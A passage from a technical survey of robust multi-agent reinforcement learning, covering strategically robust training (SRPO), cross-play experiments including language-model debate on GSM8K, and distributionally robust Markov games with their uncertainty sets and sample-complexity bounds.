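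1. **The agent plays with its adversary.** The adversary controls the partner, and the real partner does not take part in these practice games.
2. **The agent learns from the results.** It adjusts its policy to earn more with this adversary, with the usual reward for randomness.
3. **The adversary learns too.** It adjusts its policy to lower the agent's payoff, but pays a penalty for departing from what the real partner would do at that stage of training.

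SRPO's penalty keeps the adversary close to behaviour that a real partner could plausibly show. Ordinary adversarial training, in which the opponent may do anything, is often unstable and produces agents that are too cautious.

SRPO takes about twice as long to train as IPPO on the same amount of experience. When the agents are interchangeable, they can all share one policy and one adversary, which removes most of the extra training time.

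Qu and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the algorithm converges to the unique equilibrium in two-player games with a single round. For two identical players with two actions each, the proof's conditions hold only if η is more than about twice the spread of the payoffs. At that level of randomness, neither player takes either action more than about 61% of the time. The experiments used far less randomness, so the proof does not cover them.

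### Results with unfamiliar partners

The first test used a small version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. Two agents on a 5 × 5 grid receive a shared reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot. Each agent loses 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. Qu and colleagues trained 30 pairs with each method and then tested every combination of the resulting agents.

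In all 30 IPPO pairs, one agent avoided moving while its partner did the work. Their average return fell sharply in cross-play, when agents were matched with unfamiliar partners. In the SRPO pairs, both agents worked. They had higher returns than the IPPO pairs even with their training partners, and their returns hardly changed with unfamiliar ones. When Qu and colleagues varied τ, agents still free-rode at small values but not at larger ones, as in the contribution game. SRPO beat IPPO over a wide range of τ, so its advantage did not depend on careful tuning.

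In Tag, two chasers try to catch a runner. Qu and colleagues trained the runner first and then kept it fixed while the chasers learned, again with 30 runs per method. They tested the chasers with new teammates and against a runner the chasers had never met. IPPO chasers did slightly better than SRPO chasers in training, but their results fell sharply against the new runner, while those of SRPO chasers fell much less. In this game, SRPO's caution slightly lowered its training results, which is consistent with the theorem because the reward in Tag does not depend on a simple total of the agents' efforts.

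The warehouse test also changed the number of partners. Qu and colleagues trained four simulated robots to deliver shelves, then ran the same policies with up to ten robots. IPPO's delivery rate fell quickly as more robots collided. SRPO matched IPPO with four robots and did much better with ten, both when all ten shared one policy and when half of them used a policy from another training run. Each method had ten runs.

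The benefit was smaller in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another limited hints. SRPO's scores also fell with unfamiliar partners, though less than IPPO's. Success in Hanabi depends heavily on a shared understanding of what hints mean, and a cautious agent still cannot know how a stranger uses them. In Nash's matching game, hedging did not help players agree on an action either. Caution helps more with free-riding than with incompatible conventions.

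#### Debates between language models

Qu and colleagues also trained small language models to solve GSM8K, a set of school math problems, through debate. They trained each of four Qwen models separately with IPPO and SRPO. In a debate, two models answer independently, read each other's answers, and revise their own in two further rounds. The table shows how often both models gave the correct final answer when models of different sizes were paired. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

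| Pair | IPPO | SRPO | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.3% | 62.1% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 64.9% | 68.4% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.5% | 87.2% | 2.7 |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.2% | 61.5% | 4.3 |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.0% | 84.8% | 13.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 70.6% | 73.2% | 2.7 |

When the partner was an untrained one-billion-parameter Llama model, the Qwen models' own accuracy was 1.7 to 8.5 points higher with SRPO. Debates that began with one right and one wrong answer also ended more often with both models right and less often with both wrong. The SRPO models were apparently harder to mislead and better at convincing a mistaken partner.

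SRPO came out ahead in every pairing, but the size of the gain is uncertain because each model was trained only once with each method. The reported margins of error cover repeated tests of the same trained model, not variation between training runs. That variation may be considerable, since with IPPO the largest model did much better alongside the smallest one than alongside the three-billion-parameter model. The gain was 13.8 points in one pairing and averaged 3.0 points in the other five.

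Qu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They tested models with at most four billion parameters and did not test tasks in which agents use tools. Larger models may already follow bad arguments less often, which would leave less for SRPO to improve.

### What a good score does not prove

A cross-play score is an average over the partners that the researchers trained. In Overcooked, these were all agents trained to deliver onions. A partner could also stand in front of the pot to block it, but training for delivery is unlikely to produce one that does. A high average is therefore weak evidence of the lowest payoff that a partner could cause.

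The formula for the floor also does not carry over to a trained network, because it requires the true infimum and SRPO's adversary only searches for it in small steps. If the adversary misses the most harmful behaviour, any floor calculated from the value it finds will be too high. A failed attack can be misleading, as with the Go programs, where each defence that stopped the known attacks lost to new ones.

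Researchers could attack an SRPO agent the way they attacked KataGo, by training a new partner only to lower the agent's payoff, with no penalty for unusual behaviour. Qu and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Training with a varied population

The main alternative is to train an agent with many different partners. Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with fictitious co-play, a well-known method of this kind. They trained ten pairs, saved a copy of each at an early, a middle and the final stage, and trained a new agent with these 30 partners. The early copies serve as less skilled partners.

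In Overcooked, this agent did worse than the SRPO agents and did not do well even with copies of itself. Qu and colleagues explain that the pairs in the pool had all learned similar habits, including free-riding, so the new agent learned to free-ride too. The method also requires all the pairs to finish training before the new agent can start training.

This comparison covers one small game, and the researchers who ran it were proposing a competing method. Other population methods look for partners that behave differently from one another, and a better pool might have changed the result. Still, the comparison shows that adding partners helps little if they all make the same mistake.

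The two approaches also define the admissible set differently. With a population, the designer can test the agent with each partner, and the lowest result is a floor for that population. However, training usually maximises the average result, which can leave the agent weak with one or two partners. SRPO needs no list of partners and can consider behaviour that no trained partner has shown, but it weights that behaviour by its distance from the current partner. If all the current partners behave very differently from people, its penalties are centred on the wrong behaviour.

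An alternative that takes less computation is to increase the reward for randomness and leave out the adversary. Earlier work found that this improves cross-play in Hanabi, but Qu and colleagues found that it was not enough in Overcooked or Tag.

### Learning with a limit on the error

SRPO comes with no estimate of how close its agents are to an equilibrium. Gonzales and colleagues give one for more restricted tasks, which last a fixed number of steps and in which rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend linearly on known features. Their algorithm estimates the value of each combination of actions from past episodes and adds a bonus for combinations it has rarely tried. It then works backwards from the last step and solves a small game between the agents in each state it needs, finding a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

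The penalties are also more general than the one in SRPO. Gonzales and colleagues show that a hard set is a special case, with a penalty of zero inside the set and infinity outside it, so the optimal transport sets used for the car and the pedestrians fit the same framework. But some penalties can't be replaced by a hard set. Doubling all payoffs doubles the worst case over a hard set, but it does not exactly double the cautious payoff with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, so no hard set can always reproduce that payoff.

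Their main theorem limits the regret. In each episode, this is the most that any player could have gained by switching strategy alone, measured in cautious payoffs. Over K episodes, the total is at most roughly

L·B·√(K·d³·H³) + K·H·(calculation errors)

Here d is the number of features, H the number of steps in an episode, B the largest possible payoff, and L a measure of how strongly errors in later steps affect earlier ones. The first term grows more slowly than K, and quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average regret it allows per episode. The second term grows in proportion to K, so more episodes do not reduce the average regret caused by errors in solving the small games.

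The theorem shows how the error eventually shrinks, but not that it was small in the experiments. The limit on the error falls below the largest possible payoff per episode only when the number of episodes, K, is greater than about d³·H³. For the version of Overcooked tested, with d = 685 features and H = 100 steps, that is about 300 trillion episodes, but training lasted only 5,000.

#### Stability

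Gonzales and colleagues also prove that their equilibrium changes at most in proportion to errors in the estimated payoffs, and that more caution or more randomness makes the change smaller. A rule that selects the better Nash equilibrium lacks this stability. Suppose two players must choose the same action, and matching on the first action pays 1 while matching on the second pays α. The rule switches completely from one action to the other when α passes 1, so an estimation error of 0.01 can reverse the policy.

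Separately trained agents can be relied on to settle on the same equilibrium only if it is unique, and uniqueness is treated as a consequence of the penalties. But a little caution and randomness are not always enough to ensure it. The contribution game has three equilibria at η = 0.2 when τ is below about 0.83, so separately trained agents could still settle on different ones.

#### Cross-play

Gonzales and colleagues tested the algorithm in a stag hunt played on a grid, where agents collect resources before they meet. The payoffs are the same as in Ann and Bob's game, except that a hare is worth 2 instead of 3. The least cautious agents hunted stags and earned a team return of almost 60 per episode, while the most cautious hunted hares and earned about 20. When the partner sometimes took a fixed, unhelpful action instead of the one it would have chosen, the stag hunters' returns fell steeply,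 but the hare hunters kept nearly all of theirs.

The comparison measured the share of its original return that each team kept. This overstates how well the hare hunters did, because a team that keeps all of a return of 20 ends up with the same amount as a team that keeps a third of 60.

In Overcooked, caution reduced returns only slightly with familiar partners. When the partner took the unhelpful action 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return. Agents trained with Nash equilibria, or with randomness but no caution, kept less than 40%. When agents trained with different algorithms were paired, the cautious agent nearly always earned at least as much as its partner, and in the best cases two to three times as much as a partner trained with Nash equilibria.

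That ratio mostly reflects how much of the work each agent did. Both agents receive the same reward when a soup is delivered, so any difference between their rewards comes from the smaller rewards for steps such as putting an onion in the pot. The ratio suggests that the cautious agent kept working with a stranger, but it doesn't suggest that the team delivered two or three times as many soups. The cross-play tests used a single training run for each setting, compared with 30 in Qu and colleagues' Overcooked experiment.

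## Multi-agent learning when the environment itself is uncertain

The cooking agents and warehouse robots trained in a simulator and learned to be cautious only about their partners. A simulator can also be wrong about the world. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, a plan that depends on good grip can fail even when every partner behaves as expected.

Researchers protect agents against such errors by taking the worst case over a set of possible environments, called an uncertainty set. Unlike an admissible set, it does not contain other agents' strategies, so a payoff floor computed over it may fail when a partner does something unexpected.

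### Games with uncertain payoffs

Suppose Ann is sure that Bob will hunt the stag but doesn't know how much meat it will have. In a good year her share is worth 4 and in a lean year 2, while a hare is always worth 3. Her best choice depends on what she knows about lean years.

| What Ann knows | Value of hunting stag | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lean years happen 10% of the time | 3.8 | stag |
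| Lean years happen at most 20% of the time | at least 3.6 | stag |
| Lean years are possible | at least 2 | hare |

The first row follows John Harsanyi, who assumed that players know the probability distribution of the payoffs. Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas dropped that assumption in 2006. In their robust games, players know only a set that contains the true payoffs, and each chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case expected payoff over that set, as in the last row. A distributionally robust game lies between the two. Its players know that the distribution belongs to some set of distributions, and each chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff under the worst distribution in that set.

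In all of these games, each player takes the others' strategies as given. If Ann knows only that her share of the stag is worth between 3.5 and 4, and Bob hunts stag with probability *q*, then hunting stag is worth at least 3.5*q* to her. She joins him if *q* is above 6/7, or about 0.86, compared with 0.75 when her share is certainly worth 4. Her uncertainty about the payoff raises the threshold, but she still assumes that she knows *q*.

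### Robust Markov games

In a Markov game, players act simultaneously and collect rewards over several steps. Their joint action at each step changes a shared state, such as the positions of all the robots in a warehouse. The transition kernel gives the probabilities of the next state for every state and joint action. Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011) extended robust games to this setting in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*. No player knows the true data of the game, and each considers the worst case over a simple set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities. They proved that equilibria exist in these games.

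Most recent work on learning agents treats only the transition kernel as uncertain. The simulator supplies a nominal kernel. For each state and joint action, the uncertainty set contains every distribution over next states reachable by moving at most κ of the nominal probability. The radius κ therefore bounds the total variation distance from the nominal distribution, the same distance used to measure how far the family at the kerb could stray from its predicted strategy. The designer assumes a value for κ.

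The sets are usually rectangular, meaning that the worst case for one state and joint action places no restriction on the worst case for another. A player can then find its floor by working backwards from the last step, one state at a time. Without this property, the problem can be too hard to solve efficiently. The calculation for a single step, the robust Bellman step, is

value of (*s*, *a*) = reward + min over *q* of [ sum over next states *s′* of *q*(*s′*) · V(*s′*) ]

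where *s* is the state, *a* the joint action, V(*s′*) the worst-case value of continuing from *s′*, and *q* any distribution within κ of the nominal one. The value of the state itself is the average of this quantity over the joint actions that the players' policies would choose.

Suppose two robots lift a shelf and each earns 1 for it. In the simulator, the aisle is then clear with probability 0.9, with a continuation value of 6, and blocked with probability 0.1, with a continuation value of 2. The expected value is 1 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.6. With κ = 0.2, the worst-case transition kernel moves 0.2 of probability from clear to blocked, and the value falls to 1 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.8. The preceding step uses 5.8 as its continuation value, so the worst-case reductions accumulate across steps.

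If the game also has a state worth 0, such as a fallen shelf, the worst kernel moves the 0.2 probability there instead, even if a shelf never falls at this point in the simulator. The value is then 5.4.

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) states that if the true environment lies in the uncertainty set, the policy does no worse than the worst-case value. That value is computed for a joint policy, so the guarantee also assumes that the other players follow their parts of it.

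Each player has its own set of possible environments and its own worst case. If two delivery firms share a warehouse, a blocked aisle may hurt one and help the other, so they can prepare for environments that could not both be real. Each player's guaranteed minimum payoff is still valid for that player.

### Equilibria that rely on a shared signal

In a robust Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its own worst-case value by changing its policy alone. Such equilibria are hard to compute, so most learning algorithms aim for a robust coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a joint action at random and privately tells each player its own action. In this equilibrium, no player can raise its worst-case value by deciding, before hearing its action, to ignore the mediator.

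A mediator makes coordination easier but adds another point of failure. In Nash's matching game, where a mismatch gives both players −10, a mediator can toss a coin and send both players to the same choice, so each always gets 1. If one player misses the signal and tosses its own coin instead, both average −4.5. No choice of radius κ accounts for this, because the rules of the game have not changed.

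### Why a known world does not help against a change of mind

In the stag hunt, a robust equilibrium's worst-case value does not protect a player whose partner deviates. Suppose Ann and Bob know all the payoffs exactly, and the game ends after one hunt. The uncertainty set is then a single point, so the worst case over it is the ordinary payoff. Both hunting stag is a robust equilibrium with a worst-case value of 4 for each. If Bob hunts hare instead, Ann loses 4, although her only mistake was about what Bob would do.

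Sets of rival behaviour have the opposite gap, because they assume that the payoffs are correct. This applies to both Ann's 25% threshold for Bob's desertion and the optimal transport sets around an equilibrium. If a stag turned out to be worth less than 4, a floor based on that payoff would fail even if Bob never deserted.

### Fictitious uncertainty sets

Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed what they call a fictitious uncertainty set, which combines the two kinds of error. For each state and each of her own actions, a player averages the nominal kernel over what the others are expected to do, which gives one distribution over next states. The set contains every distribution within κ of that average.

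The result depends on whether the worst case is taken before or after averaging over the other agents' actions. Suppose a rival is expected to go left or right with equal probability, and the next state is worth 1 to the player after left and 0 after right. With a separate set for each joint action and κ = 0.2, the worst case is 0.8 after left and 0 after right, which averages 0.4. A fictitious set averages first, which gives each state a probability of 0.5, and then moves 0.2 of the probability to the bad state, which leaves 0.3.

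| κ | Floor with separate sets | Floor with a fictitious set | Payoff if the rival moves κ of its probability from left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the world works exactly as simulated. A rival who goes left only 30% of the time already pushes the player's payoff below the 0.4 guaranteed by the separate sets, but the fictitious floor of 0.3 holds.

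This works in general because shifting some probability between the others' actions shifts at most that much between next states. A fictitious set with radius κ therefore covers the next-state distributions that result from any deviation of up to κ, whatever the motive. If the others deviate by 0.1 and the simulator is also wrong by up to 0.1 for each joint action, a radius of 0.2 covers both. Larger deviations are also covered if they lead to nearly the same next-state distributions.

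The radius covers the combined deviation of all the other agents, so it may have to grow with their number. If nine partners each deviate independently 2% of the time, at least one of them deviates about 17% of the time.

#### What happens to the rewards

Shi and colleagues write that each agent faces an "overall environment" player who can change both the dynamics and the other agents' policies. However, this player affects only the next state. Their worst case does not cover rewards, and the immediate reward is still averaged over the actions expected of the other agents. They note that reward uncertainty could be treated similarly, but they omit it.

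In the one-shot stag hunt, this omission removes the protection. Ann receives her payoff immediately and there is no next state, so her floor for hunting stag is 4 at every κ, even though Bob can still reduce her payoff to 0.

A designer can avoid the problem by giving the reward one step late, so that the next state records what Ann caught and she receives her reward when she gets home. If Bob is loyal, hunting stag then leads to "stag caught". The worst-case kernel moves probability κ from that state to "nothing caught", so Ann's guaranteed payoff is 4(1 − κ). This guarantee holds if Bob deserts with probability up to κ.

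But the same set also lowers the floor for hunting hares by the same proportion, to 3(1 − κ), although Bob cannot spoil a hare hunt. Hunting stag therefore has the higher floor for every κ below 1. When the set contained only Bob's possible desertions, Ann switched to hares once their probability could exceed 25%. The fictitious floor is correct, but it no longer distinguishes the plan that depends on Bob from the one that doesn't.

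#### The argument from human behaviour

Shi and colleagues also defend their order of averaging with evidence from behavioural economics. In laboratory games, people seem to form an overall expectation of what the others will do and then apply caution to that expectation. The fictitious set follows the same order, whereas the older sets apply caution separately to each action the others might take. The evidence supports the order of the steps, but it does not show that a hard limit in total variation distance predicts what people do, and Shi and colleagues did not test their sets on human play.

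They prove that a robust Nash equilibrium exists for every radius. As with a strategically robust equilibrium, the centre of each player's set depends on what the others play, so they have to show that there are policies and sets consistent with each other.

### How many samples the agents need

A learning algorithm usually learns about the nominal kernel by sampling from a simulator, because it has no explicit description of the kernel. Each sample is a random draw of the next state for a chosen state and joint action. Ten agents with five actions each have 50 individual actions in total, but 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) joint actions in every state. An algorithm that has to sample every joint action quickly becomes impractical as agents are added. Researchers call this problem the curse of multiagency.

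In ordinary Markov games, agents can learn without building a table of joint actions. Each agent learns by playing how well its own actions do against what the others currently play. This works because a single draw of the next state gives an estimate of the future payoff that is correct on average.

This shortcut fails for worst cases, as Wang (2026) shows in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the next state is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability and κ = 0.5. The true worst case is 0, because the adversary can move all the probability from the good state to the bad one. The worst case computed from a single draw is 0.5 if the draw is the good state and 0 if it is the bad one, so the estimate averages 0.25, which is too high. Wang proves that no formula based on a single draw is correct on average for every kernel.

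#### Three ways round the problem

The DR-NVI algorithm was published in 2024 by four of the researchers who later developed fictitious sets. It estimates the next-state distribution for every joint action, so its sample bound grows with the product of the agents' action counts.

The fictitious set keeps the number of samples from growing with the product of the agents' action counts, because the algorithm only has to estimate the transition kernel averaged over the other agents' current policies. It can sample this kernel by drawing their actions from those policies. It uses a batch of draws for each estimate, since an estimate from a single draw would be too optimistic.

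*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) keeps a separate uncertainty set for each joint action but uses a simpler kind, the contamination set, in which the next state follows the nominal kernel with probability 1 − κ and is arbitrary otherwise. The worst-case value is (1 − κ) times the average next-state value under the nominal kernel plus κ times the value of the worst state. A single draw from the nominal kernel gives an unbiased estimate of this.

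The contamination set is simpler than the total variation set but covers fewer distributions. For the two robots, with κ = 0.2 and the blocked aisle as the worst state, the continuation is worth 4.88 under contamination and 4.80 under total variation, because contamination takes probability from good and bad states alike. In the left-right example, contamination gives a guarantee of 0.4, which fails against a rival who goes left 30% of the time. The guarantee holds against a rival who plays the even mix with probability 0.8 and anything otherwise, the same kind of opponent as in Ganzfried's safe equilibrium.

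In November 2026, Wang removed the product without changing the total variation sets. The agents play a joint action, and the algorithm draws a batch of next states for that joint action only. Every agent computes its own worst case from this same batch. With *n* draws, the average error is at most the range of the continuation values divided by 2√*n*, regardless of the number of states. If the values span 5, the average error with a batch of 100 is at most 0.25. Each agent then shifts towards the actions that did well, and the record of their play becomes the mediator's instructions.

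#### Comparing the bounds

In the table, H is the number of steps, D is the smaller of H and 1/κ, and *g* is the largest amount any player could still gain, in worst-case terms, by ignoring the mediator. "Product", "sum" and "largest" refer to the agents' action counts. The last two columns assume H = 10, κ = 0.2, *g* = 1 and five actions per agent.

| Algorithm | Uncertainty set | Samples per state grow as | 3 agents | 10 agents |
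|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-NVI | total variation, per joint action | H³·D·product/*g*² | 625,000 | 49 billion |
| Jiao and Li | contamination, per joint action | H³·D·sum/*g*² | 75,000 | 250,000 |
| Shi and colleagues | total variation, fictitious | H⁶·D·sum/*g*⁴ | 75 million | 250 million |
| Wang | total variation, per joint action | H⁵·D⁴·largest/*g*⁴ | 313 million | 313 million |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the bounds grow, not how many samples a designer should plan for. The constant in Wang's bound can be as large as 8,224. All four results assume a simulator that the algorithm can set to any state, and Wang's also assumes known rewards. All four algorithms find coarse correlated equilibria. DR-NVI can also find a robust Nash equilibrium, and Jiao and Li's algorithm can do so in two-player zero-sum games.

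In this example, Wang's bound is smaller than DR-NVI's from seven agents upwards. At *g* = 0.1, Wang's bound is 10,000 times larger because it depends on the fourth power of *g*, while DR-NVI's is only 100 times larger, so Wang's is smaller only from ten agents upwards. Wang leaves open whether the fourth power is necessary.

Jiao and Li's bound is the only one known to be nearly optimal for its kind of uncertainty set. They prove that any algorithm needs on the order of H³·D·largest/*g*² samples per state, where "largest" is the largest action count. Their own bound is the same except that it uses the sum of the action counts, which differs by at most a constant factor when the number of agents is fixed.

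The algorithms in rows two and four solve different problems, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. A designer who can accept contamination sets needs far fewer samples. Total variation sets give a stronger worst-case guarantee but take more simulation time.

More caution also makes learning easier in these bounds, because D falls as κ rises. With 100 steps, D is 100 when κ is 0 but only 10 when κ is 0.1. An adversary who can redirect a fraction κ of the probability at every step reduces the advantage of being in a good state, so the values of good and bad states differ by at most 1/κ if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

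A 2023 algorithm by Ma and others had already avoided the product, but only for very small uncertainty sets. Jiao and Li report that the algorithm requires a radius κ no larger than the smallest nominal transition probability divided by the number of steps H. In a ten-step game with one transition that happens 1% of the time, κ could be at most 0.001.

### Learning without a simulator

Farhat and colleagues study agents that have no simulator to reset and learn by acting in the nominal environment, so they cannot practise in the worst case. If the worst kernel leads to states that the nominal environment never reaches, such as the one with the fallen shelf, the agents never learn what to do there. Farhat and colleagues construct a game of this kind in which every algorithm's total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so its average performance never catches up.

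Even without such states, the total shortfall from a robust Nash equilibrium can grow with the square root of the number of episodes times the number of joint actions. The MORNAVI algorithm estimates the transition kernel from the agents' past observations and adds a bonus for state-action combinations they have rarely tried. It then computes a robust equilibrium, plays it for an episode and updates the estimate. It learns efficiently with total variation sets, though its bound includes the product of the action counts. For Kullback-Leibler sets, the bound contains a factor of e to the power 2H², which is about 10⁸⁷ for a ten-step game and makes the bound too large to be useful in practice.

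Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, replace the table of states and joint actions with learned functions, such as neural networks. Their bound depends on a measure of how well errors measured in training predict errors under the worst kernel, not directly on the number of joint actions. If the functions have no structure to exploit, this measure grows with the number of states times the number of joint actions.

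They also exclude next states that have zero probability under the nominal kernel. This makes learning possible, but it causes the same problem as the Kullback-Leibler divergence did for the car at the crossing. If a stag hunt with Bob always succeeds under Ann's nominal kernel, it also always succeeds under every other kernel in the restricted set.

### An experiment with four agents

Wang reports no experiments, and neither do Shi and colleagues. Ghosh and colleagues ran a small experiment on a four-agent version of a two-agent game from Farhat and colleagues. Each agent chooses once between a safe and a risky action. The group falls into a trap with probability (0.6 + shift) × (share of agents who took the risk). If it escapes the trap, the reward tends to be higher the more agents took the risk. The agents trained with a shift of 0, and the researchers then raised the shift without further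 training.

| κ in training | Average return, no shift | Average return, shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no caution) | 0.366 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.214 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.262 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.259 |

Slightly cautious training lost less than a tenth of the return in the expected environment and kept most of it in the changed one. Training with κ = 0.1 helped considerably even though the shift at test time was four times as large. Values from 0.2 upwards all gave similar results, so a designer would not have needed to guess κ precisely.

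By these figures, κ = 0.3 raises the average return if a shift of 0.4 occurs in more than about 12% of deployments. The same calculation gives about 20% in the main comparison, which used more test episodes. The difference gives a fair idea of how imprecise these estimates are. Each entry averages three training runs, and the cautious agents' returns at a shift of 0.4 have standard deviations of about 0.14.

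In their experiment, Ghosh and colleagues also trained the agents independently, although their theorem requires computing an equilibrium. The results therefore support the general idea of robust training more than the algorithm they analysed.

In the same game, if all four agents choose the safe action, the chance of the trap is zero at every shift, so no error about the shift can hurt them. If one agent switches to the risky action, the chance rises to 15% with no shift and to 25% with a shift of 0.4. The experiment tested agents only with the partners they had trained with, so its results provide no evidence about such a switch.

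### Choosing between the two kinds of set

Uncertainty sets over the environment suit a designer who controls all the agents. If one company runs every robot in a warehouse, it knows their policies, and its main worry is that the floor, the motors or the shelves differ from the simulation. In poker the rules are known exactly and only the opponent's strategy is uncertain, so the set should contain the strategies the opponent might use. Cars from different manufacturers on a wet road need protection against both uncertain road conditions and uncertain behavior by the other cars.

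With both, it matters whether the designer sets one limit or two. Suppose Ann is paid when she gets home, any hunt may fail with probability up to 0.1, and Bob may desert with probability up to 0.4. Her floors are:

| What the set covers | Stag | Hare | Higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed hunts only (0.1) | 3.60 | 2.70 | stag |
| Bob's desertion only (0.4) | 2.40 | 3.00 | hare |
| Both, with separate limits | 2.16 | 2.70 | hare |
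| Both, with one fictitious set (κ = 0.5) | 2.00 | 1.50 | stag |

All the floors in the last two rows are valid, but using the fictitious set leads to choosing the stag, whose true floor of 2.16 is lower than the 2.70 that hares would guarantee. A single radius cannot account for Bob being much less reliable than the weather, or for his reliability mattering to only one of the two plans.

Separate limits are better when the designer knows which agents can affect which outcomes, but the calculation then has to search over kernels and strategies together, and none of the sample bounds above covers that search. A fictitious set is easier to learn with, and it makes sense when the other agents exert their influence mainly through the state, as when robots block one another's aisles. Either limit could also be replaced by a penalty, like the deviation penalties used to train the AI teammates.

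Estimates of the two limits also differ in how long they stay useful. An engineer can estimate κ by comparing the simulator with logs from the real warehouse, and the floor does not become more slippery when a robot learns to plan for it. But Bob can respond to Ann's plans, so a record of how often he deserts stops being useful once he notices that she has changed them.
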